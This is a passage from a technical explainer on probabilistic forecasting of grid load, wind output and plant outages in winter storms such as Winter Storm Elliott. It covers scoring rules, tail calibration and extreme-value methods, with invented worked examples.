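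| Peak demand | 23,167 | 280% | Goggin |

MISO's *Missouri Public Service Commission Update* (2026) gives "average daily wind generation" of 3.1 GW for the storm of 22 to 27 January. This average is hard to reconcile with the later figures in the table and seems to fit only the hours when wind generation was low.

Neither side's comparison shows whether the wind forecast was good. Accredited capacity is set for a whole season, so wind output can be far above or below it even on a day when the forecast was exactly right.

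Accreditation is also a poor measure of how gas plants performed. Goggin puts gas output in MISO at 37% below its accredited level, but the same-day outage rate at only 7%. Some of the difference could come from available plants that MISO did not need to run.

The same confusion arises in Texas. Energy Bad Boys compares the 6,957 MW of wind at the demand peak on 26 January with the 16,287 MW that ERCOT's monthly outlook had assumed for the riskiest hour. The outlook was a planning assumption for the month, so the gap of more than 9 GW is not a day-ahead forecast error. CBRE, a property consultancy, says by contrast that Texas wind "overperformed".

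MISO's errors in forecasting demand are better documented than its errors in forecasting wind. Modo Energy puts demand on 23 January at 3.1 GW above forecast, while CBRE says demand exceeded forecasts by up to 7.4 GW during the storm. The figures may refer to different hours. RTO Insider's *MISO Details Pricing Issues, Slow Market Solves During Winter Max Gen Emergency* (2026) also says MISO forecast too little demand. MISO counted 38 GW of unplanned plant outages and reductions on 23 January and 40 GW the next day, when it declared the emergency. Low wind therefore coincided with higher demand than forecast and unplanned plant outages.

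### Plant outages that depend on the weather

Planners have traditionally given each plant a fixed probability of being out of service and assumed that plants fail independently. *A time-dependent model of generator failures and recoveries captures correlated events* (Murphy, Sowell and Apt, 2019) lets the probabilities depend on temperature and load instead. It uses 23 years of PJM records covering 1,845 generators, of which 1,111 had enough failures and recoveries to fit a model.

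In their model, a plant is either available or at least partly out of service. Each hour, an available plant fails with probability f and a failed plant recovers with probability r. Both come from logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability between 0 and 1. If conditions stay constant, the share of time that a plant is out settles at

share out = f / (f + r)

In an invented example, f is 0.1% and r is 1.9% on a mild day, so 5% of plants are out. In severe cold, f rises to 0.5% and r falls to 1.5%. The share of plants out then climbs gradually towards 25%, reaching about 17% after two days. In a fleet of 100 plants, about 17 would then be expected to be out. If each plant instead had a constant, independent 5% chance of being out, the chance of finding 17 or more out at once would be about one in 100,000.

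Murphy and colleagues tested their model on data from 2016 to 2018 they had not used to fit it. The correlation between predicted and actual weekly outages was 0.67, compared with 0.11 for the usual method. In very cold weather, every type of plant except nuclear performed worse than the usual method assumes, and gas and diesel plants did especially badly.

This is good evidence that temperature matters, but weaker evidence about the worst hours, because a weekly average can hide a bad night. The model's largest underestimates came during Hurricane Sandy and the polar vortex of 2014, when many gas plants ran out of fuel. The model treats plants as independent once temperature and load are known, so it doesn't account for a pipeline failure that stops several at once. *Modeling Dependent Outages of Electric Power Plants* finds strong evidence, from Texas and the western US, that outages depend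 on each other through the plants' fuel.

*A multi-stage probabilistic framework to estimate gas-fired generator performance* (Mahmud and Dubey, 2026) also accounts for how long the cold lasts. Its index sums the degrees below freezing over the current hour and the previous 24, giving slightly less weight to earlier hours. In the most severe conditions in the paper's New York data, there was a 24% chance each hour that a new cold-related failure would begin somewhere in the state's gas fleet. If that rate lasted a day, at least one new failure would be almost certain.

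Like a good forecast of iced turbines, the model separately estimates the probability that a failing plant stops completely and its output if it doesn't. In the worst conditions, an affected plant kept 13% of its capacity on average. The 95% range is wide, from 3% to 30%, because the data include only 153 failures and show which state each plant is in but not its exact location.

To calculate the margin, an operator can simulate tomorrow many times. Each time, the operator draws a weather scenario, calculates load, wind and solar output from it, and draws each plant's state using that scenario's temperatures. The share of simulations with a negative margin is the estimated loss-of-load probability.

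Estimated unmet demand depends heavily on the temperature at which plants are assumed to fail. In the simulations in *Winterization of Texan power system infrastructure is profitable but risky*, unmet demand since 1950 totals about 6 TWh. The total rises to about 16 TWh if all plants fail at temperatures 3°C higher, and falls to less than 2 TWh if they fail at temperatures 3°C lower.

Modelling temperature does not always mean buying more capacity. According to Carnegie Mellon University's summary of a 2020 study by Murphy, Lavin and Apt, buying capacity monthly or seasonally could have cut PJM's reserve margin from 26.6% to 22.9%. The study leaves the risk from long spells of extreme weather to further research.

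### Building a joint forecast

One way to combine separate forecasts is a copula, a function C that joins their distributions F and G into a joint distribution:

P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y))

Forecasters can estimate the copula C from pairs of past PIT values, which show whether unusually high load tends to coincide with unusually low wind. The choice of copula matters most in the tail. Under the common Gaussian copula, the dependence between two quantities weakens as events become more extreme. With a correlation of 0.5, if one quantity is in its worst 5%, the other has a 24% chance of being in its worst 5% too. For one-in-1,000 events, this chance drops to about 5%. In a real freeze, the dependence could strengthen instead. A Student t copula allows extremes to coincide more often, but a few cold spells are too little data to estimate how often.

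Weather ensembles are another way to capture how load, wind, solar and outages depend on each other. A weather service runs its model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and the operator puts each run through the load, wind, solar and outage models, so a run with a stronger cold front has load, wind and outages to match. If a forecaster corrects the distributions separately, they can put the corrected values back in the order they had in the ensemble, so that the coldest run still has the highest load. An ensemble can still be too narrow, and it does not include shared causes outside the weather, such as a pipeline fault.

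### Scoring a joint forecast

The energy score extends the CRPS to several quantities at once. If y is the list of outcomes, and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, then

energy score = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary distance between two points and E is the average over draws. It is a proper score and detects errors in the averages and widths well, but it responds only weakly to errors in dependence.

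Suppose the excess of load over its forecast and the shortfall of wind below its forecast each have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 GW. Their true correlation is 0.8, but a forecaster treats them as independent. The forecaster gives a 0.13% chance that together they will reduce the margin by more than 8.5 GW, when the true chance is 1.25%. Yet the forecaster's expected energy score is only 2.9% worse than the true distribution's.

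The variogram score looks at the gap between quantities instead:

variogram score = (|y₁ − y₂|ᵖ − E|X₁ − X₂|ᵖ)²

With more than two quantities, the forecaster adds up this score over all pairs. In the example, the strongly correlated errors stay close together, so the independent forecast predicts gaps that are too large. That forecast's expected score is nine times as bad as the true distribution's with p = 2, and 2.4 times as bad with the more usual p = 0.5.

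However, this score cannot detect an equal shift in both quantities. If the load forecast is 2 GW too low every day and the wind forecast 2 GW too high, the gap between the two errors stays the same, even though the margin is 4 GW smaller than forecast. The score is therefore best used with the energy score.

Rank histograms can show what kind of error a joint forecast has. With 50 scenarios for a single quantity, the outcome can rank anywhere from 1st to 51st, and if the forecast is calibrated, each rank occurs about equally often over many days. For several quantities, the analyst first reduces each scenario and the outcome to one number, such as its average rank across the quantities. In the example, the averages vary too little across the independent forecast's scenarios, so outcomes pile up at both ends of the histogram.

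### Checking the margin itself

The analyst can also use the margin as that one number. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* shows that there are few restrictions on which number to use, so the analyst can choose one that suits the purpose. The ordinary checks then apply to the margin: PIT values, coverage, CRPS, and separate results for days that were forecast to be cold. Since shortages are rare, it also helps to test the forecast probability of a thin margin, such as one below 5 GW.

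The operator has to compare the outcome with the plan as it stood when the forecast was issued. Otherwise, emergency imports and extra plants started at the last minute would make a bad forecast look good.

MISO already makes a similar comparison. For 21 January 2025, its model predicted an uncertainty of 14.5 GW, and MISO raised one type of reserve to cover the 99.7th percentile of risk. MISO reports that conditions differed from the previous day's plan by 11 GW, mostly because of unplanned plant outages. The model correctly identified that day as the most uncertain of the storm, but one day within a 99.7% limit is weak evidence of calibration. After the January 2026 storm, MISO concluded that the model needed improvement and that it should plan for every hour of the day instead of concentrating on the peak.

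The margin can be well calibrated even when the load and wind forecasts are wrong, because their errors can cancel out. If both forecasts are 2 GW too high, the margin is right, but it will become wrong when new wind farms increase the wind error. The operator therefore still needs to check each forecast separately.

A margin for the whole region can also be misleading when power lines are full. On 24 January 2026, MISO's margins were negative in its northern and central areas while some of its reserves were stranded in the south. Such an operator needs a separate forecast and calibration check for each area that full lines can cut off.

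## December 2022 to January 2025: demand under-forecast in Winter Storm Elliott, and the winters after

In the Texas freeze, the seasonal outlook was far too low, but the day-ahead load forecasts were probably close. PJM had the opposite problem in Winter Storm Elliott, which crossed the eastern United States from 21 to 26 December 2022. Despite the extreme weather, PJM's load peaked at 136,010 MW on 23 December, slightly below the 136,867 MW it had expected for an ordinary winter's peak, but its day-ahead forecasts were about 7 to 9% too low.

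### Misses across the eastern grid

Power plant failures were again the main cause of the emergency. Unplanned outages peaked at 90,500 MW at once, and operators in the Southeast shed more than 5,400 MW of load (FERC and NERC, *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott*, 2023). The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) made the largest cuts, which reached 3,000 MW and lasted nearly eight hours in total (FERC and NERC, *December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott Grid Operations*, 2023). PJM came close to shedding load but avoided it.

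The inquiry compared the peak loads of eight operators on 23 and 24 December with the forecasts they had made one to four days ahead. Only eight of the 64 forecasts were too high. The mean absolute percentage error was 11.25% for 23 December and 8.51% for 24 December, far above the usual target of 3%. These averages include the four-day forecasts, so the day-ahead errors were generally smaller. All 64 forecasts concern a single storm, so they are weak evidence of a general bias.

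FERC and NERC's review *January 2025 Arctic Events* (2025) puts the largest under-forecast by any operator in Elliott at 12.5%. One operator in the Carolinas had a day-ahead peak error of 10%. Another in the Southeast was off by 4.7% at its peak, and TVA by 4.25%.

PJM's demand forecast error would have been harmless if the plants had worked. PJM started 23 December with about 158,000 MW of capacity that owners had reported as available, which would have left a surplus of nearly 22,000 MW even at the actual peak. But by 8:00 the next morning, about 46,000 MW of its plants were unexpectedly out of service.

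### How PJM revised its forecast

Sotkiewicz's (2023) talk *Winter Storm Elliot PJM Performance*, which is critical of PJM, lists successive forecasts for the evening of 23 December and the following morning. The errors are relative to the load PJM would have had if it had not paid some customers to use less.

| Hour forecast | Forecast made | Load (MW) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00, 23 December | 5:45, 22 December | 123,499 | −9.3% |
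| 18:00, 23 December | 11:45, 22 December | 125,821 | −7.6% |
| 18:00, 23 December | 11:45, 23 December | 125,475 | −7.9% |
| 18:00, 23 December | 17:45, 23 December | 130,409 | −4.3% |
| 8:00, 24 December | 5:45, 23 December | 119,745 | −8.6% |
| 8:00, 24 December | 17:45, 23 December | 120,177 | −8.3% |
| 8:00, 24 December | 23:45, 23 December | 126,155 | −3.7% |
| 8:00, 24 December | 5:45, 24 December | 129,244 | −1.4% |

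The demand forecast for 18:00 on 23 December hardly changed over the preceding day, and just before that hour it was still nearly 6,000 MW too low. The forecast for the next morning rose by only 432 MW in the twelve hours before 17:45, then by almost 6,000 MW in the next six hours. PJM's staff considered about 3,000 MW of slow-starting plants during the evening peak, but by then it was too late to get them running in time.

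PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) explains part of the delay. On 22 December, PJM's staff raised the peak forecast for the next day from 124,600 to 127,000 MW. On the morning of 23 December, load came in below the forecast. The staff concluded that the holiday was holding demand down and would continue to do so on 24 December. But load climbed all day as temperatures fell, and the evening peak was about 9,000 MW above the forecast.

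Automatic correction could have led to the same mistake. A Kalman filter would have lowered its forecasts after the low morning load, just before the cold arrived.

There was no warning in PJM's forecasts from earlier in the month either, as the daily peak error exceeded 3% only once from 1 to 23 December. PJM's forecasts were single numbers. If its forecast for 8:00 on 24 December had instead been a normal distribution centered on that number, with a standard deviation of 3%, the chance of a load at least as high as the actual one would have been about one in 1,200. A distribution based on the month's ordinary errors would therefore have been much too narrow.

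The size of the forecast errors depends slightly on an estimate of how much demand customers cut. PJM first estimated the reduction at 7,400 MW over the two days, then lowered the estimate to about 3,500 MW. That uncertainty is much smaller than in Texas, where load shedding left many thousands of megawatts of demand unmeasured.

### Why demand was higher than forecast

A backcast, which reruns the load model on the actual weather, divides the error into two parts:

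forecast − actual load = (forecast − backcast) + (backcast − actual load)

The first part comes from the weather forecast and the second from the load model. Suppose the forecast was 120 GW, the backcast 124 GW and the actual load 131 GW. The weather forecast then accounts for 4 GW of the shortfall and the load model for 7 GW. Some operators ran backcasts after Elliott and found that their forecasts were still off after correcting for temperature, so inaccurate weather forecasts explained only part of their error.

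One cause was how fast the temperature dropped. Temperatures in PJM's region fell by 29°F (16°C) in 12 hours on 23 December, the sharpest fall in a decade, according to Energy Connects' *Biggest US Grid Had 23% Power-Plant Failure in December Storm*. Heaters normally switch on and off at different times, so only some of them draw power at any moment. In a rapid drop, they have to run constantly to keep homes at the same temperature. If 1,000 heaters use 10 kW each, they draw an average of 6 MW when they run 60% of the time and 10 MW when they all run constantly.

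Strong winds also pushed cold air into buildings. FERC and NERC cite an estimate that such leaks commonly account for 30 to 75% of the heat that homes need in winter, so a load model that uses only temperature can miss a large effect of wind on demand.

The holiday made past data less useful because few holiday weekends in the operators' records had also been unusually cold. Most operators expected demand to fall because businesses and schools were closed, but in the extreme cold it did not fall as it usually does. A model can learn the effect of cold from working days and the effect of Christmas from mild years, but if it adds the two effects together, it may be wrong about a very cold Christmas.

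Electric heating may have added to the error. A home with a heat pump can use up to four times as much electricity in an hour at −10°F (−23°C), with backup heaters running, as at 32°F (0°C). PJM studied federal heating statistics and found no shift to electric heating large enough to explain its low forecasts. That is compatible with the inquiry's point that existing heaters use much more power in extreme cold, which a model can miss even if no more homes switch to electric heating.

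Most operators in the inquiry trained their models on about three years of data, and so did PJM. One operator faced temperatures three standard deviations below its normal December lows, and its training data contained no loads at such temperatures. PJM's ten highest winter peaks in Sotkiewicz's list all date from January 2019 or earlier, so a three-year window ending in December 2022 contained none of them.

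The older records did contain relevant days, such as 30 January 2014, which Sotkiewicz points to. Temperatures were similar that day, and the load of 136,437 MW was within 0.2% of the load on the evening of 23 December 2022. A single match chosen afterwards doesn't establish a reliable forecasting method, and demand can change a lot in nine years. But Sotkiewicz makes a good case that PJM should have relied more on the weather and less on the calendar.

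### What models do beyond their training data

Load models that are equally accurate on familiar days can give very different forecasts in unfamiliar cold, because they extrapolate differently.

A decision tree forecasts the average load of the matching group of past days. Any temperature below the coldest in the training data falls into the coldest group, so the forecast stops rising as the temperature drops further.

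A regression extrapolates along the curve its designer chose. A straight line keeps the same slope, while a quadratic gets steeper at a fixed rate. Lee and Dessler's estimate of 82 GW for demand in the Texas freeze depended on an assumed curve.

How a neural network extrapolates depends on its design. Many modern networks are built from units that are flat up to a threshold and then rise in a straight line, so beyond the last threshold the forecast also continues in a straight line. Forecasts from networks built from S-shaped units eventually level off. In both cases, the few coldest days in the training data largely determine how the forecast continues.

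In an invented example, evening load on a grid with many heat pumps depends only on the temperature T in °C:

load = 30 + 0.5 × (10 − T) GW, if T is −5 or higher

load = 37.5 + 1.2 × (−5 − T) GW, if T is below −5

Each degree of cooling adds 0.5 GW of demand until the backup heaters start at −5°C, and 1.2 GW after that. Demand then rises faster because a backup heater delivers only one unit of heat for each unit of electricity, while a heat pump can deliver two or three by moving heat from outside.

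The training data contain one evening at each whole degree from 10°C down to −8°C, so only three of the 19 evenings are cold enough to need backup heating. The temperature then drops to −15°C in a storm, and load reaches 49.5 GW. The tree in the table puts the three coldest evenings in one group, and the other models are fitted by least squares.

| Model | Forecast at −15°C | Error |
|---|---|---|
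| Decision tree | 39.9 GW | −9.6 GW (−19%) |
| Straight line | 43.7 GW | −5.8 GW (−12%) |
| Quadratic curve | 46.5 GW | −3.0 GW (−6%) |
| Two straight lines meeting at −5°C | 49.5 GW | 0 |

The straight line misses by 12% in the storm, although its average error on the evenings it was fitted to is only 0.33 GW, or about 1%. A neural network that extrapolates in a straight line would also be right if it had learned the full slope of 1.2 GW per degree. If it had learned a slope of only 0.9 because cold evenings were scarce, it would forecast about 47.4 GW.

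Only the model with two lines is exactly right, because its designer knew that the slope changes at −5°C. Real data also contain noise. If other influences move load by a standard deviation of 1 GW, three cold evenings leave the steeper slope uncertain by about 0.27 GW per degree, even if the forecaster knows the rest of the curve. At −15°C, ten degrees below the change in slope, that makes the forecast uncertain by about 2.7 GW.

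Combining models, as PJM does, helps only if their errors partly cancel. The average of the four forecasts is 44.9 GW, which is still 4.6 GW too low. An operator could at least tell from the wide gap between them that the day is unfamiliar. In even deeper cold, a model that continues the steep slope could forecast too much, because heating demand can't rise much further once every heater is running constantly.

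### What the inquiry recommended

FERC and NERC recommended that operators find out what drives load in extreme cold, study their past under-forecasts and share what works. They called combining smart meter data with AI a promising way to do this, for example by showing how much of an area's load comes from heating. Operators that understood their forecasting process did somewhat better than those that treated it as a "black box", though the inquiry does not separate the effect of that understanding from other differences between the operators.

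Two operators, Santee Cooper and Louisville Gas and Electric/Kentucky Utilities, had added a margin to their forecasts to allow for error, and they had the lowest average errors for 24 December. This is weak evidence for adding a margin, because almost any upward adjustment would have helped in a storm when nearly all forecasts were too low. An operator would need to check the same margin on cold days when load was below the forecast.

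FERC and NERC note that some operators underestimated demand in four of the last five extreme cold events. Because investigators chose events that had endangered the grid, partly through high demand, even well-calibrated forecasts could look too low in this record, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma.

The inquiry also recommended planning several days ahead for a range of outcomes instead of a single forecast. It described how SPP groups past errors in load, wind and plant outages by weather, then uses them to estimate the possible shortfall for each hour of the next seven days, including a 90/10 case and a 99.5% case. Grouping errors by weather suits a freeze better than using one error margin for the whole year. But by the ranking argument behind conformal prediction, a 99.5% limit requires at least 199 comparable past errors, and few operators have that many from severe cold.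 The inquiry added that better load forecasts alone could not have made up for the plant failures.

### The storms of January 2024 and January 2025

Forecast accuracy was mixed in January 2024, when Winter Storms Gerri and Heather brought severe cold. According to a chart in PJM's *Winter Storm Gerri* (2024), PJM's peak forecasts stayed within about 3% of actual load from 13 to 17 January. But the largest under-forecast by any operator was 14%, worse than in Elliott.

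Forecasts were more consistently accurate in January 2025. FERC and NERC's review of that period covered ten operators, 22 days and several storms. Each operator's load peaked between 21 and 24 January, and its day-ahead forecast error at the peak was below 3%.

| Operator | December 2022 | January 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator in the Carolinas, peak | 10% | – | below 0.5% |
| Operator in the Southeast, peak | 4.7% | 1.69% | 0.5% |
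| TVA | 4.25% | – | 2.73% |
| Largest under-forecast by any operator | 12.5% | 14% | 9.2% |

A very small error at one peak is weak evidence that a forecaster is accurate, because someone whose errors have a standard deviation of 2% will land within 0.5% about one time in five. The result for all ten operators is stronger evidence. If each operator's errors had a standard deviation of 3% and were independent of the others', all ten would stay below 3% only about 2% of the time. The errors were not fully independent, though, since the operators faced the same storms and probably used some of the same weather forecasts.

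The largest under-forecasts mostly came early in the storms, as the weather worsened. For six of the ten operators, the largest under-forecast of the month came between 3 and 8 January, two weeks or more before the highest loads. By the later peaks, forecasters had recent cold days to learn from. In Elliott, by contrast, PJM's load peaked on the first day of severe cold.

### Better models, better weather forecasts or an easier test

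Several operators changed their load models after Elliott. The operator in the Southeast added wind speed, which addresses one of the causes the inquiry named, though its reliability coordinator attributed most of the improvement to staff experience. TVA brought its long-term and short-term forecasting teams closer together. PJM took what the review calls a "risk-based approach", which made its forecasts too high for a few hours. This kind of approach can prevent dangerous under-forecasts without making the model more accurate.

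Better use of weather forecasts may also have helped. ERCOT began using four weather forecasting models, and the operator in the Carolinas added real-time weather monitoring. But the errors in the table combine errors from the weather forecast and the load model, so we can't tell which improved. The two can also cancel. If temperatures don't fall as low as forecast, as the review notes happened in some gas-producing regions, a load model that underestimates the effect of cold can still produce an accurate demand forecast.

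The January 2025 storms were an easier test for forecasters than Elliott in one respect, because temperatures fell more slowly. Operators had named Elliott's rapid temperature drop as a reason for their forecast errors. FERC and NERC took the largest 12-hour temperature drop to below 15°F (−9°C) at each weather station and averaged the results. In the region that includes much of PJM, the average was about 37°F (20°C) in Elliott, 16°F (9°C) in January 2024 and 18°F (10°C) in the coldest storms of January 2025. The contrast was similar in the Southeast.

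The load was still hard to forecast in some respects. PJM set a new winter record of about 145 GW in January 2025, and three other operators in the review also set records. The cold also came over a holiday weekend, though not Christmas. PJM's largest error of the month, 3.54%, fell on that holiday, so unusual calendar days remained a weakness.

The evidence is consistent with some real improvement, particularly at operators that changed their models to fix known faults, but it does not show how much. FERC and NERC say milder weather may explain part of the better performance. An operator could separate the explanations by running its 2022 load model on the actual weather from January 2025, and its 2025 model, trained without Elliott data, on the actual weather from Elliott. If the old model also did well in January 2025, then that month's loads were easier to predict or the weather forecasts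 were better. If the new model came much closer to Elliott's loads than the old one had, the load model itself had improved.

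## 2024 and 2025: a definition and a test of tail calibration

The forecasts that failed in Winter Storm Elliott were single numbers, so they gave no probability of a higher load. A probabilistic forecast would give one, but a control room could rely on it only if someone had checked the forecast's upper tail. Brehmer and Strokorb had proved that scores cannot provide this check, so Allen and colleagues defined tail calibration and built a test for it. The test checks whether load passes a very high threshold as often as the forecasts imply, and whether it then exceeds the threshold by as much as they imply.

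### How often and how far

Let t be the threshold, for example 70 GW. The probability that load Y ends up more than x above it has two factors:

P(Y > t + x) = P(Y > t) × P(Y > t + x, given Y > t)

The first factor is how often load passes the threshold (occurrence), and the second is how far it then goes (severity). A forecast F implies a value for each. Its probability of passing the threshold is 1 − F(t), and its distribution for the amount above the threshold is the excess distribution:

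F_t(x) = (F(t + x) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

This is the part of the forecast above t, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. In an invented example, a normal forecast with a mean of 66 GW and a standard deviation of 3 GW gives a 9.1% chance of a load above 70 GW and a 0.38% chance of one above 74 GW. If the load exceeds 70 GW, the forecast chance that it also exceeds 74 GW is 0.38 / 9.1, or 4.2%.

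The excess PIT is the probability that the excess distribution gave to values at or below the outcome:

Z_t = F_t(Y − t) = 1 − (1 − F(Y)) / (1 − F(t))

If load reaches 74 GW in the example, the excess PIT is 0.96. Only days with load above the threshold have one.

A forecast is tail calibrated if it meets two conditions as t rises towards the highest possible load. The occurrence ratio must approach 1:

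occurrence ratio = (number of days with load above t) / (sum of the forecast probabilities 1 − F(t) over all days)

The excess PIT values must also become evenly spread between 0 and 1. No one can test at the limit, so analysts check both conditions at one or more high thresholds.

Checking only high-load days normally makes even a perfect forecast look too low. This test avoids that bias because the excess distribution is already conditioned on load exceeding t, and the occurrence ratio counts every day, including those below t. The test also compares excesses on the PIT scale instead of in gigawatts. Far out on a light tail, nearly every excess is smaller than 1 GW, so two very different forecasts would both give "less than 1 GW" a probability near 1 and would look alike.

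### Why a forecast must meet both conditions

Suppose a forecaster knows the true distribution but halves every probability above 70 GW. The excess distribution doesn't change, so the excess PIT values are evenly spread and the forecast passes the severity check. But load exceeds 70 GW twice as often as forecast.

Allen and colleagues also describe the opposite, less obvious failure, in which a "misinformed" forecaster gets the frequency right on average but can't tell which days are dangerous. In an invented version, load exceeds 60 GW every evening, and the excess follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 GW on one evening in ten and 1 GW on the others. The forecaster issues the wide distribution on one evening in ten and the narrow one on the rest, but picks the evenings at random. Load passes 70 GW on about 1.4% of evenings, as often as the forecasts imply, so the occurrence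 ratio is 1. However, nearly all of those evenings are dangerous, and the forecaster issued the narrow distribution on most of them. About 58% of the excess PIT values therefore fall in the top tenth of the range, compared with 10% for a calibrated forecast.

Ordinary calibration does not guarantee either condition. The "unfocused" forecaster, whose random shifts of 2,000 MW cancel out, has perfectly even PIT values. With a true mean of 50,000 MW and a standard deviation of 2,000 MW, load exceeds 54,000 MW on 2.3% of days, but the forecasts give an average probability of 5.1%, so the occurrence ratio is 0.44. At 56,000 MW the ratio falls to 0.21. A forecast can also be calibrated above a high threshold but badly wrong about ordinary loads, so an operator needs both kinds of check.

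A stricter version of the test sorts the days into groups by information available beforehand, such as forecast temperature, and computes both measures in each group. A forecaster who issues the same long-run distribution every day can be tail calibrated overall but would fail in the coldest group, because load exceeds the threshold on those days much more often than the forecasts imply. The stricter test is more useful to a control room, but it leaves fewer extreme days in each group.

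### The generalized Pareto distribution

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a record, explains what a correct tail usually looks like. For most common distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(excess > x) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ sets how quickly large excesses become rare. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−x/σ). If ξ is negative, the tail ends at σ/|ξ| above the threshold.

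Forecasters can use the formula to extend a distribution beyond the data. They first estimate a moderately high quantile q(τ₀) by ordinary means and then calculate a more extreme one:

q(τ) = q(τ₀) + (σ/ξ) × [((1 − τ₀)/(1 − τ))^ξ − 1]

The table applies both formulas to invented data with a 95% quantile of 70 GW and a scale of 1.5 GW.

| Shape ξ | Type of tail | Chance that a load above 70 GW also passes 75 GW | 99.9% quantile |
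|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | Ends at 77.5 GW | 0.4% | 74.1 GW |
| 0 | Exponential | 3.6% | 75.9 GW |
| 0.2 | Power law | 7.8% | 78.9 GW |

Load probably has a ceiling, so a negative shape parameter is plausible. But a few dozen exceedances are rarely enough to distinguish −0.2 from 0, and the chance of load passing 75 GW differs ninefold between the two values.

Suppose the excesses of both the outcomes and the forecasts approach generalized Pareto distributions, the forecasts' scale does not vary randomly from day to day, and the occurrence ratio approaches 1. Allen and colleagues proved that the forecasts are then tail calibrated exactly when their shape and scale match those of the outcomes.

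If each day's tail is exponential but its scale varies with the weather, the pooled record of all days can have a power-law tail. A forecaster who estimated the tail's shape from the pooled record and used it in every daily forecast would then overstate the extremes, even though the shape fitted the record well.

*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review, distinguishes extreme outcomes from extreme inputs. The quantile formula helps only with extreme outcomes that occur under conditions for which the model already has data. For extreme inputs, such as cold more severe than any in the data, the review describes methods that rescale inputs and outcomes so that their relation becomes nearly a straight line. Forecasters can extend that line a limited distance, which depends on the amount of data.

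### Rainfall in central Europe

Allen and colleagues tried their test on day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 weather stations in 2017 and 2018, which gave 81,548 pairs of forecast and outcome. They compared four versions of a forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF): the raw ensemble of 51 runs, a smoothed version of the ensemble, and two statistically corrected versions. One corrected version assumed a logistic distribution and the other a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, which can have a heavier tail.

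The raw ensemble was too narrow, and its tail calibration worsened as the threshold rose from 5 to 15 mm. Smoothing improved the tail but worsened overall calibration. The two corrected forecasts, logistic and GEV, both looked well calibrated in the ordinary PIT check. However, the logistic forecast's tail was far too light, while the GEV forecast's tail was much closer to the outcomes. Choosing by average score would have selected the logistic forecast, the worse one for heavy rain, because its CRPS was about 1% better.

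The GEV forecast did not fully pass formal tests either. The table gives its p-values, each the probability of a deviation at least as large as the observed one if the forecast were calibrated.

| Threshold | Occurrence | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 10 mm | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 15 mm | 0.04 | 0.83 |

At 10 and 15 mm, the other three forecasts had p-values of practically zero on both tests. The thresholds of 5 and 15 mm are roughly the 97th and 99.5th percentiles of earlier rainfall, which suggests about 2,400 exceedances at 5 mm and 400 at 15 mm. With 2,400 exceedances, a test can detect errors too small to matter in practice. The tests also treat all pairs as independent, but one storm can bring heavy rain to dozens of stations on the same day, so the true p-values should be higher.

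### The test on invented load data

Suppose a grid operator has three winters of probabilistic load forecasts and chooses a threshold of 70 GW. The daily probabilities of exceeding it are close to zero on mild days and much higher on some cold ones, and they add up to an expected 6 days. Load actually exceeds 70 GW on 12 days, so the occurrence ratio is 12/6 = 2.

If the expected number is 6, the probability of a count of 12 or more is about 2% under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events. A count that high would be fairly strong evidence that the forecasts underestimate the probability of high loads.

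The evidence is weaker if the 12 days belong to only four storms. If storms in this region bring three such days on average, the forecasts implied about two storms, and a Poisson count with a mean of 2 reaches 4 or more 14% of the time. The problem is error shared across a storm's days, such as one misjudged cold front that raises load above the forecast on all three. Clustering alone is not a fault in a forecast, which can correctly give high probabilities to three days in a row. The appropriate probability is therefore between 2% and 14%, depending on how much of the error the days of a storm share.

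The analyst then looks at the sizes.

| Storm (invented data) | Days above 70 GW | Excess PIT values |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.88, 0.91, 0.96 |
| B | 5 | 0.72, 0.83, 0.90, 0.94, 0.97 |
| C | 2 | 0.35, 0.58 |
| D | 2 | 0.21, 0.66 |

Seven of the 12 values lie above 0.8, where a calibrated forecast would have two or three. If the days were independent, the probability of seven or more would be 0.4%. But all seven come from storms A and B. If all days within a storm had the same error, there would be only four independent values, and the probability of at least two exceeding 0.8 would be 18%.

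Both results suggest that the forecast tail is too light, because load passed the threshold more often than forecast and then exceeded it by more than forecast. If the ratio were 2 but the excess PIT values were evenly spread, the forecaster could keep the shape of the tail and double its probability. If the ratio were 1 but the excess PIT values were near 1, the forecasts would have the right number of extreme days but underestimate how high load would go on those days.

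Allen and colleagues also combine the two checks in a single curve:

R(u) = (number of excess PIT values at or below u) / (sum of the forecast probabilities of passing t)

For a tail-calibrated forecast, R(u) is close to u everywhere. In the invented data, R(0.8) is 5/6, or 0.83, which is almost perfect. This is because there are too many high loads but too few small excesses, and the two errors happen to cancel at that point. The curve climbs steeply only after it, reaching 2 at u = 1. An analyst therefore needs the whole curve and should also look at the occurrence ratio and the excess PIT values separately.

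### How many extreme days a test needs

Even a flawless record proves little if it is short. Suppose an operator follows the forecast's 99% quantile on very cold days and counts a miss whenever load exceeds it. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent days is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

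After ten very cold days without a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, and after 30 such days it could be nearly 10%. To show that the rate is no more than 1%, the operator needs about 300 days without a miss, which takes 30 years if there are ten very cold days a year. If there is one miss in n days, the upper bound on the rate is about 4.7/n, so the operator needs roughly 475 days.

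This standard is also hard for a good forecast to meet. A forecast with a true miss rate of exactly 1% has only a 5% chance of going 300 days without a miss. A more realistic aim is to rule out a miss rate above 5%, which takes about 60 days without a miss. The same forecast has a 55% chance of doing that.

Days in the same storm count for less. If storms last m days and the errors within a storm have correlation ρ, a common approximation for the equivalent number of independent days is

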